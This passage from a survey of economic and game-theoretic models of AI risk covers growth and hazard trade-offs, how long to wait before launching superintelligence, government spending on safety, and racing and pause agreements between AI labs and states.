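For AI, ζ could be above 1. Developers learn from each model how the next might go wrong, and they lose some of those lessons if they start training the next one before studying the last. Several new systems arriving at once can also overwhelm evaluators. But one good test might catch the same fault in many systems, which would lower ζ. These papers assume a value of ζ and don't estimate it, so whether haste itself is dangerous remains an open question.

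### What a good planner would do about transition risk

The last column of the table is much more favourable to speed. Once the planner is paying for safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With γ = 1.5 and β = 2 the limit is 5, and with γ = 2 it is 3. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption that year. That one sacrifice reduces the risk from everything under development. For example, halving the risk of each of two experiments might mean halving consumption for two years if they happen one after the other, but for only one year if they happen together.

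This works for some safety measures but not others. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory at once, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Similarly, in AI safety, a better method for reading a model's internal reasoning could help every developer, but each new model still needs its own tests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the advantage of doing things at once.

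The limit also has little bearing on the next few decades, because it applies only after the planner has started to pay for safety, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. Until then the limit is 1, the same as with no policy. The result also depends on the planner reacting strongly. With ζ at 1, when the speed of progress doubles, the planner cuts consumption by a further 24 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts. No government has proposed anything like that in response to faster AI.

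The 2025 version of the paper allows for both state risk and transition risk. In a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The growth rate that minimizes total risk can then be finite, but it is always above zero if there is any state risk.

The safest speed can be above zero but still far below today's. If ζ = 2 and safety policy is fixed, then at v times today's speed, state risk per level of technology is proportional to 1/v and transition risk to v. The safest value of v is therefore the square root of the ratio of today's state hazard to today's transition hazard. In 2020, Trammell guessed in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that if the present hazard were 1 percent a century, 0.8 percentage points would come from things that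 already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, and 0.2 from current research. On those figures, the safest speed would be twice today's. If AI development made the transition hazard 20 times the state hazard, the safest speed would be less than a quarter of today's.

Trammell gave these figures in reply to a commenter who thought that halting growth would remove most of the danger. The commenter started from Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of roughly a 19 percent chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century, then took out advanced AI and most other future technologies, which left between 0.3 and 4 percent. Trammell replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies that don't exist yet, so a halt today would hardly lower today's hazard, but he agreed that the model left out "experiments that might go wrong". Both were right, because a halt does little for safety this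 year but could prevent most of the risk that Ord expects later in the century.

### Speeding up capabilities without safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires an acceleration of everything that affects the hazard, including vaccines, treaties, security and safety research. They give a counterexample in which this fails. Suppose the hazard is technology A multiplied by an index x of how exposed people are. Safety measures lower x by the calendar, as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is

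h = (1 + t)^(k − 2)

Cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and k = 0.5, humanity has a 98 percent chance of never destroying itself. With the same starting hazard and k = 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. The chance of survival is 83 percent after a century and 54 percent after a thousand years, and it eventually approaches zero.

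AI capabilities could easily speed up more than AI safety does. More chips and more automated research speed up capabilities directly. Money and computing power can't do much to speed up some of the work that makes AI safe, such as passing laws, negotiating with other countries, or watching how systems behave over years of use. Suppose a decisive launch would carry a 20 percent risk today, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each calendar year. A launch in 20 years would carry a 2.4 percent risk, but if developers doubled their speed and launched in 10, the risk would be 7 percent.

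Two early objections to Aschenbrenner's first paper made this point about AI. The commenter who raised the raindrops also relayed arguments from Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two long-standing writers on AI risk. Dai argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives safety work more time to catch up. Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power, so faster growth favours unsafe AI.

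Trammell's later comments in the thread did not address either argument, but Alex Holness-Tofts, who wrote a series of posts about the paper, replied to both. He told Dai that safety depends on how many resources people put into it, not on how much time they have, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the time. To Yudkowsky he said only that the model doesn't cover that kind of detail. His reply to Dai is reasonable, since delay is useless if nobody does any safety work, but it doesn't show that extra wealth would go to safety work or that extra spending could replace lost time.

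Gan models in more detail how a developer might use the time. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI along the way, a figure taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

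Gan supposes that a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 1 percent a month and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them. The regulator therefore has enough time, but not much to spare.

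The best plan Gan finds is to do safety research first, then follow the original development schedule after a delay. Computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to repeat what would have taken half of them. The rest can continue safety research. Even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to fulfil both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. The gain comes from the research done during the delay, since delay alone doesn't make each step safer. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive that research is.

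AI may also speed up safety research. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Bostrom relies on the same idea when he expects a burst of safety progress. If that idea is right, capabilities and safety are less separate than in the counterexample, though a developer still has to assign computers and people to safety.

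An appendix to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft limits the result to faster movement along the path technology would have followed anyway. Subsidizing a risky technology that nobody would otherwise have built doesn't necessarily lower cumulative risk. Neither does speeding up a risky technology without the technologies that would protect against it, which is close to what a company does when it speeds up frontier AI but not biosecurity or international agreements.

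Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin had raised a similar concern about Aschenbrenner's first paper. They argued that the danger will depend on which technologies people develop, in what order, and on how stable their institutions are, which no fixed pair of exponents can capture. For example, if safety work is weak now but becomes powerful once reliable AI can help with it, estimates based on today's evidence would be too pessimistic. They concluded that the paper should change people's beliefs only a little, because equally reasonable assumptions can easily reverse its main results.

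They did think some of its lessons were robust, including that richer people will want to spend more to preserve their future, and that a theory of a temporary time of perils doesn't need a long list of guesses about particular inventions. They also replied to the common complaint that the model ignores the order of inventions, saying that slower growth in the model slows safety research as well, so it doesn't put safety further ahead. That defends the model's logic, but it also means the model can't show whether slowing AI alone would be dangerous.

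Trammell advised Snodin and Holness-Tofts on their posts and later rewrote the paper. The new model still treats technology as a single sequence, so their concern about the order of inventions remains.

### When governments underspend on safety

Greater wealth lowers risk in the model because a planner uses it to buy safety. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that actual governments spend far too little on it. They say that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for other policies, justifies much more spending even without counting the benefits to future generations.

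The case looks strong on their estimate that spending $400 billion over ten years would cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the United States paid all of it and counted only its own 340 million people, the spending would prevent about 340,000 expected deaths, at roughly $1.2 million each. Discounting the benefits at 5 percent a year for the whole decade would raise that to less than $2 million, well below the roughly $10 million that American agencies consider worth paying to prevent one death.

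Actual spending appears to be tiny next to the $40 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's proposal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, which is a four-hundredth of that amount. They think Ord's figure is much too low, since it omits the cost of regulations and of measures that also serve other purposes.

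Underspending can reverse the argument for growth. If the planner in the 2024 simulation never acted, the chance of catastrophe would reach 50 percent in about 135 years with technology growing at 2 percent a year, and in about 84 years at 4 percent. Humanity doesn't survive in either case, but with faster growth the chance reaches 50 percent about half a century sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that slowing down could help when policy is poor, but only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that wealth eventually brings. This condition is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because if developers build superintelligence within a decade or two, a policy failure needs to last only that long to be decisive.

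Shulman objected more broadly in 2020 that, by using a planner, the model assumes away "approximately all of the problem". A planner who weighed everyone's consumption against everyone's safety would build no nuclear weapons. Such a planner would also have learned enough from earlier coronaviruses, such as SARS, to stop Covid-19 quickly, and would spend far more on AI safety research. The world did none of this, Shulman argued, because each country bears only part of the global damage, politicians care about their terms and careers, and countries fear one another.

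Trammell replied that the model assumes away much, but not nearly all, of the problem. He thought that neglect of the long term caused more underspending than the division of the world into countries. He thought the United States might pay ten times as much to prevent extinction if it cared about foreigners as much as about Americans, but would pay many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting the future. He considered ordinary carelessness in the pursuit of profit somewhat more worrying than arms races, though he said he could easily be convinced otherwise.

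Shulman answered that the threat to people alive today is already enough to justify strict regulation. A rational world government that saw a 1 or 10 percent chance of AI destroying society would spend immense sums and delay dangerous systems. He also doubted that patience would help much in a world of rivals. Someone who cares about the far future may care even more about who controls it, and so have a stronger reason to race. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarian rule.

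Shulman has the stronger argument on the cost of prevention. Prevention would cost less than $2 million per American life saved, so impatience alone can't explain why governments don't pay for it. But Trammell's point still matters for much more expensive measures, which only people who care about future generations would support.

### How long to wait if only humanity's survival counts

Superintelligence might itself bring state risk to an end, by protecting people from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other AI systems. In a 2021 model that Gan cites, Binder asks when to launch such a system if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Until the launch, there is a background hazard h from everything else. The launch risk p and the rate of safety progress r work as in Bostrom's model, and a successful launch ends the danger. The chance of survival with a launch at time t is

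e^(−ht) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))

A little more waiting costs a fraction h of that chance and adds a fraction rp/(1 − p). The two balance at the launch threshold:

p* = h/(h + r)

Binder uses a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, which gives a threshold of about 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is 29 years. In Bostrom's model, with the same initial risk and rate of progress, the best wait is less than a year.

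The difference comes almost entirely from which deaths count as a harm of waiting. Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals, at 2.5 percent a year, while Binder counts only human extinction. The next table shows the results of applying Binder's rule to other hazards.

| What waiting exposes people to | Yearly hazard | Launch threshold | Best wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction only | about 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years |
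| Trammell's rough figure for 2020 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| Binder's assumption | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Destruction of one country by war | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Individual deaths, as in Bostrom | 2.5% | 19% | under 1 year |

The discount rate has much less effect if a successful launch removes the background hazard but otherwise leaves life unchanged. Adding a pure time preference of 3 percent a year then lengthens Binder's 29-year wait to 31 years. Discounting reduces the value of the whole future, so it shrinks both what a safer launch would protect and what a later launch would lose, whereas the background hazard counts only against waiting.

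As in Bostrom's model, impatience favors an earlier launch if superintelligence also makes life much better. With the same 3 percent discounting and life twice as good after launch, the best wait falls from 29 years to 5. Impatience can therefore matter a great deal, but only for people who hope superintelligence will improve their lives as well as help them survive.

Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or their country's, than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear war might estimate its own hazard at about 1 percent a year and accept a risk of almost 9 percent, nearly ten times what is best for humanity. He worries that publishing a safety technique could then backfire by making AI safe enough for a selfish government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else.

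The model alone doesn't quite support that worry. The selfish government would eventually have launched when the risk fell to its 9 percent threshold, so a technique that lowers the risk makes the launch earlier but no more dangerous. Publishing the technique does harm only if people would have used the lost years for something better, such as agreeing to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

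Binder's rule also implies that never launching is a mistake if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level. Humanity would then eventually die out without a launch, so at some point any chance of a successful launch is worth taking. But that point can be a long way off. Waiting ten years at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year lowers the chance of survival by about 1 percentage point. If safety work keeps up its pace, the same wait reduces a 20 percent launch risk to 7 percent.

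### When faster progress brings the end forward

Speed can change the date of a catastrophe even if it doesn't change the probability. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) shows that the usual argument for progress is extremely sensitive to this. If humanity will end on a fixed date, advancing everything by a year means skipping a year at today's quality of life and gaining one at the final quality, which could be far higher. If advancing progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity still skips the year at today's quality but gains nothing in return.

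Suppose a year of life is worth 1 now and will be worth 10 just before humanity ends. If progress comes a year sooner and the date of the end stays fixed, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains one worth 10, for a net gain of 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing. Whether faster progress is good therefore depends on what destroys humanity. An asteroid would hit at the same time either way, but a disaster caused by a new technology would come sooner if people invented the technology sooner.

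MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, notes that the loss depends on how people measure the future's value. If that value comes from using a fixed stock of resources, rather than from a stream of good years, using the resources faster doesn't change the total.

Ord concludes that the case for progress in general is weak until people know more about how progress and extinction are connected. The growth models examine this connection and add a possibility that Ord's two cases leave out: if state risk will eventually decline, faster progress may prevent extinction altogether. For AI, however, many of the feared disasters follow from reaching a certain level of capability, which is closer to Ord's case where progress makes extinction come sooner.

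Even so, launching sooner could still be better. Suppose developers could bring a launch forward by ten years without changing its 20 percent risk of extinction, and life afterwards would be twice as good. If humanity would otherwise last until some fixed date, launching early brings an 80 percent chance of gaining the equivalent of ten ordinary years and a 20 percent chance of losing ten, for an expected gain of six years. But if ten years of safety work could have cut the risk from 20 to 7 percent, launching early also lowers the chance of survival by 13 percentage points. When the future is long, the expected loss from that is far larger than six years.

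Ord suggests focusing on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change where humanity is going as well as how soon it gets there.

### Targeted safety measures

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a compatible conclusion from the opposite starting point. They think people who care only about lowering cumulative risk should often welcome new technology, and should support safety measures that are well targeted and do little harm to progress in general.

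Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion in spending easily meets that test. It is about 0.064 percent of what the world will consume over the decade. Even if the spending permanently set technology back by the same proportion, the loss would be about 12 days of growth. In the 2024 simulation, a delay of that length adds roughly 0.003 percentage points of cumulative risk, while the spending removes 0.1 points, about 30 times as much.

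A commenter in the thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* put the same idea in terms of the Kuznets curve. People could flatten the peak instead of rushing over it, by spending a larger share of their resources on safety while growth continues. He thought people worried about existential risk were mostly doing this already.

Reducing other dangers helps too, because it makes waiting safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that safety research and work on other existential risks are probably robustly good, but that faster AI progress is not. It also warns that slowing AI could do harm if other risks build up, or if unused computing power accumulates and allows a sudden jump later. In Binder's model, halving the background hazard to 0.05 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 29 to 36 years and halves the risk at launch.

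A delay that applies only to the most capable AI systems is also narrower than a general halt to growth. Medicine, clean energy and defences against pandemics could still improve, though without help from the strongest models. The cost of such a delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If Gan's scenario assumes the right productivity, the cheapest way to keep both promises to the public is to spend seven and a half months on safety before continuing. This would cost customers about 4 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

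## Rivalry and impatience in models of the race

A laboratory that stops for seven and a half months to work on safety gives its rivals that long to overtake it, so developers may hurry even if none of them is impatient. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to mean that each company would slow down only if the others did.

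That is weak evidence, because a chief executive risks nothing by blaming competitors. Models of races separate rivalry from impatience more cleanly, because one can change the discount rate, hold the rivalry fixed and see how much the speed changes.

### How patience sustains restraint

Suppose two developers decide every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets R = 3. If both race, each gets P = 1. If only one races, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because in any single year each developer gets more by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

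Repetition can change the outcome if each developer threatens to race forever once the other has raced. Let d be the discount factor, the weight of next year's payoffs relative to this year's. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T once and P in every later year, or T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint can last if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A discount rate of 5 percent a year gives a d of 0.95, far above the threshold. The developers would have to discount at more than 69 percent a year before impatience alone made them race.

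But a race to superintelligence may not last many rounds. Suppose there is also a chance h each year that the race ends for good, after which neither side can reward or punish the other. Next year's payoffs then get a weight of d(1 − h). With d = 0.95 and h = 0.5, the weight is 0.475, which is too low to sustain restraint. Perfect patience (d = 1) would barely help, since it raises the weight only to 0.5.

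The incentive to cheat depends on what might end the race. If the race can end only when racing causes a catastrophe, developers who hold back keep their full discount factor of 0.95. Restraint is then worth 60 and cheating less than 6, so the danger of catastrophe gives developers a reason to keep the agreement. If the race ends when somebody wins, a developer close to winning could take the prize by cheating and would face no later punishment.

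It also matters how quickly rivals notice cheating. The political scientist James Fearon works this out for states in continuous time. In Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, a cheat enjoys the higher payoff for a time Δ before the other side detects the violation and responds. Restraint can last if

ρΔ ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]

With the payoffs above, the right side is 0.69. At a discount rate of 5 percent, rivals could take almost 14 years to notice a breach and the agreement would still hold. An even chance each year that the race ends adds 0.69 to the discount rate, which cuts the time to about 11 months. Also raising the discount rate from 5 percent to 33 percent, the average in experiments with money, would cut it only to 8 months, so in a short race most of the difficulty of keeping an agreement comes from how soon the race may end.

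### How patience can delay an agreement

Rivals have to settle an agreement's terms before they can keep it, and patience can do harm at that stage. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each holds out until one gives in. Two AI powers might disagree, for instance, over whether to freeze the leader's advantage or let the other side catch up first. A state that cares more about the future gains more from getting its preferred deal and minds the wait less, so it has more reason to hold out.

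In his example, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, measured against no agreement. The first row below gives his figures, and the others apply his formula to lower discount rates.

| Discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 3% | 3.3 years | 26% |
| 1% | 10 years | 10% |

These are the slowest outcomes the model allows. Real negotiators can also offer compromises, and Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory then gives no clear answer. If both sides know each other's interests and can propose any split, they usually agree immediately, whatever the discount rate. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. Because patience sometimes produces a standoff, a negotiator can't assume that far-sighted governments will sign quickly.

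In the model, states also settle sooner when a deal will matter for only a limited time. Governments that expect superintelligence within a few years may therefore have less reason to haggle, though they are also more tempted to cheat after they sign.

### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how fast developers go when they have no agreement. It separates a laboratory's reasons for speed and quantifies each. The scenario is again Gan's 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

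Three labs compete. Each picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, keeps 5 percent for safety and leaves the rest to customers. A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−ρt) × (B + qΠ)

- H is the cumulative risk from all three labs' systems, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake
- t is the date on which the lab reaches the final milestone
- B is what the company is worth then if it doesn't win the prize
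- Π is the prize, meaning the extra value of commercial leadership, and q is the lab's chance of winning it

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three labs were level.

Now let M be the amount by which another month would lower cumulative risk if all the labs took it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, a month's delay costs the group only the discount rate, because some lab wins the prize in any case. The group accepts the delay if M is at least ρ. A lab that delays alone lowers the total risk by only a third of M, and it also gives up some of its chance at the prize. In equilibrium,

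M = Nρ + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, here one half.

Gan uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. A jointly governed group would therefore accept a month's delay in exchange for a cut in cumulative risk of 0.25 percent, while a racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

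| | Computing power for capability research | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts the full danger of its research, contest remains | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| No contest, each lab ignores the others' losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between racing and a common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of it. If the labs first count the full danger of their own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

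Gan doesn't test a case without discounting, but the equilibrium condition shows that with ρ at zero and the contest unchanged, a racing lab would still require 7.5 percent. Interpolating between the published results suggests that the labs would then devote about a third of their computing power to capability research and run a risk of about 70 percent. Removing the discounting would therefore lower the risk by 5 percentage points, compared with 63 for ending the contest.

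Discounting also gives labs a private reason to hurry. Without a contest, the hurdle is Nρ, which is zero for labs that don't discount, the same as under a common rule. Ignoring other people's losses leads to extra speed only if a lab has a private reason to hurry, which in this model can only be impatience or the prize.

Other changes to the rivalry also have large effects. With two labs instead of three, the share of computing power going to capability research drops from 50 to 11 percent, and the risk falls to 53 percent. With four labs, the share rises to 95 percent. If one of the three labs slows to the common pace on its own, as some companies did for short periods in 2026, its rivals reduce their share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace.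 This ignores foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

### How much discounting could explain

The contest's large share results partly from how the model is calibrated. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. The contest term therefore includes any speed that the discount rate and the ignored losses don't explain. If labs hurry because investors want quick returns, or because their leaders want to see the results in their lifetimes, that hurry is still counted as an effect of the prize.

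If the labs actually discount at 12 percent a year, discounting and the ignored losses would account for 3 of the 8.3 points, a share of 36 percent rather than 9 percent. At 33 percent a year they would account for all 8.3 points, and the labs would race at full speed even with no prize to win. Extreme impatience could therefore produce the same speed as rivalry, though 33 percent is an implausible rate for valuing a company.

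The answer also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk. The last row is calculated from the equilibrium condition.

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Cut in risk for which a racing lab accepts a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of that hurdle from discounting and ignored losses | 9% | 44% |
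| Share of the gap the contest explains, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share it explains, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |
| Discount rate that would explain full speed with no contest | 33% a year | 7% a year |

Delay adds less safety when full speed is less dangerous, so a lower discount rate is enough to make a lab refuse to delay. Many companies would consider 7 percent an ordinary rate of return. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, even a 3 percent discount rate is enough, and Gan finds that labs would devote half their computing power to capability research even without competition.

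So people who disagree about the danger should also disagree about why developers hurry. Someone who thinks that going at full speed would probably end in catastrophe has to assume a strong rivalry to explain why anyone would choose it. If the chance of catastrophe is the 5 or 10 percent typical of surveys of AI researchers, ordinary discounting and indifference to other companies' losses could fully explain the hurry. Gan points out that the model's probability of catastrophe should be higher than these survey estimates, because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

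Even the common rule maximizes only the three labs' own value. It leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so it isn't a standard for what would be best for the world.

### Why a catastrophe for everyone may deter nobody

In Gan's model a greater danger still slows the labs. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that near the end of a race it may have no effect at all. Two rivals can each launch a powerful AI. It is worth W if it works, and a share s of that goes to whoever launches second. Launching costs I. With probability p the AI causes a catastrophe, which costs each side D. The expected payoffs are

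- for the side that launches: (1 − s)(1 − p)W − pD − I
- for the side that waits: s(1 − p)W − pD

The expected loss from catastrophe, pD, appears in both lines. When a side asks whether to go first or let the other go first, it subtracts one line from the other and the loss cancels. Going first is better when

W > I / [(1 − 2s)(1 − p)]

and D is no longer in the condition.

Suppose the winner takes a prize worth 100, launching costs 10, and a launch carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000. The side that launches expects −130 and the side that waits expects −200, so launching is better by 70 even though both sides expect to lose. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, the figures would be −1,930 and −2,000, and launching would still be better by 70. Tan calls the range of prizes for which launching has an expected loss but is still better than waiting the "suicide region".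 In this example it runs from 12.5, above which launching first is better than waiting, to 262.5, above which launching has a positive expected value. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

A nuclear standoff is different because a country that doesn't attack can expect to remain unharmed. Its payoff from waiting is roughly zero, so the harm from a war still counts against attacking and deters it.

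Tan says the cancellation holds whatever the players' discount rates, because a launch by either side exposes both to the same catastrophe at the same time. An impatient government may give that catastrophe less weight than a patient one, but it gives it the same weight whichever side launches. Tan contrasts this with Growiec and Prettner's argument that fear of extinction makes people impatient, and sees the two as separate reasons a greater danger fails to stop a race.

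Benefits that everyone shares cancel in the same way. If a successful AI would cure a disease for people everywhere, no matter who built it, the cure adds the same amount to both payoffs. A leader who wants longer life for everyone therefore has a reason to want superintelligence soon, but no reason to prefer launching it themselves.

### What the cancellation needs

The most important assumption is that the rival will launch if this side doesn't. In the example, both sides get zero if neither launches. If one side launches when the other would have waited, it gets −130 instead. Mutual waiting is therefore stable as long as each side trusts the other to wait, and a larger catastrophe makes it more stable. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with this result, in which both sides hold back once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies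 that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while in a race already under way each side should expect the other to keep going. That may be true near the finish, but it is a belief about the rival that the payoffs alone don't establish.

The rival must also be about to launch. Suppose it would take another year, and safety work during that year would lower the risk from 20 to 18 percent. Waiting then reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 2 percent of D, which outweighs the advantage of 70 if D is more than 3,500. The discount rate also matters again. At 5 percent a year, this threshold falls to about 2,400, because a catastrophe next year counts for less than one today. Impatience favours waiting here, as it sometimes does in Bostrom's model.

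The result also requires both sides to lose equally in a catastrophe, which Tan lists among the model's limits. If the side that launches would lose 1,000 but the other side only 900, the losses no longer cancel out, and the prize needed to make going first worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 37.5. An accident that began in the developer's own country could create this difference, as could a legal penalty. Tan proposes making developers post money that they forfeit if they launch without a safety certificate. To match what a planner would choose, the penalty would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, which nobody could pay. Sharing the prize would instead reduce the reward for winning, and if the loser got half, neither side would gain by going first.

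Both sides must also be equally careful. A developer might think its own launch would carry an 18 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's 20 percent. It then gains an extra 20 from going first if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and an extra 200 if the loss would be 10,000, so fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan thinks this describes several AI companies whose leaders say they must stay at the frontier because others would be less safe. A developer who believed its rival was more careful would have the opposite incentive.

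Tan places the current race between the United States and China in the suicide region, and points out that both countries sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. But the paper doesn't estimate the prize, the cost or the risk. The two countries could also have sped up because their governments didn't believe the warnings.

### When the discount rate drops out

The two models in which firms choose how far to develop a technology give more general conditions. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms improves its technology until it chooses to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that stops keeps the technology it has built, but any advance by either firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

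Suppose the next step would raise a firm's profits by 10 percent if its rival stood still, but carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The firm takes the step. Its rival does the same, which cuts the gain to 2 percent, so both firms have accepted a 5 percent risk for a 2 percent gain. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the step raises all later profits by the same percentage and puts all of them at risk. The discount rate dropped out of Jones's first model of AI and growth for the same reason. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that competition leads to excessive risk "even with risk-neutral, patient agents".

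If the risk of the next step rose above 10 percent, each firm would stop as soon as it saw the other stop. With perfect information, both stop by that point. If they learn of each other's decisions only after long delays, both may continue until disaster strikes. At high risk, then, a lack of information and trust keeps the firms from stopping, and greater patience would not remedy it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety improves at a steady pace g, measured against a top development speed of 1, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. For two level firms, the value of keeping pace with safety and the value of racing are

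- keeping pace: 1/[ρ − g(α − β)]
- racing: 1/[ρ + λ − (α − β)]

Keeping pace is better if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), a condition that doesn't depend on ρ either. But racing remains an equilibrium until λ reaches (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, firms can sustain restraint if the hazard is at least 0.5 per unit of the model's time, but they may still race at any hazard up to 1. Between those values, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

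Impatience matters again if the danger grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety. The worst years of a race then come late, and an impatient firm gives them little weight. In one of their examples, with a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, both racing and restraint are stable. Recomputing the example shows that permanent racing is unstable at a rate of 1.5 and that restraint can't be sustained at a rate of 10. These rates don't correspond to yearly percentages, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real race.

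### The size of the prize

The catastrophe cancels out of Tan's comparison, but the prize remains, and its present value depends on the discount rate. Suppose the winner receives an equal amount every year forever, the loser receives nothing, launching costs 10 upfront, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, going first is worthwhile if the prize is more than 0.625 a year. At 1 percent, the threshold falls to 0.125, so a more patient rival will race for a prize one-fifth the size.

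This supports Carl Shulman's argument that people who care about the distant future may care even more about who controls it. Similarly, if a country expects its rival's lead to become permanent, then the more it values later years, the stronger its reason to take a risk while it still can. An impatient company would respond more to prizes that come quickly, such as next year's revenue.

### Keeping an agreement while computing power grows

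*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

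The harder problem is that the agreement is worthwhile only for a limited time. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Computing power keeps growing, so two years later the follower would need less than six. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster, and in Gan's example the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 32 months. Without that reduction, the limit rises to about 25 months if both sides do verified safety research at the same rate.

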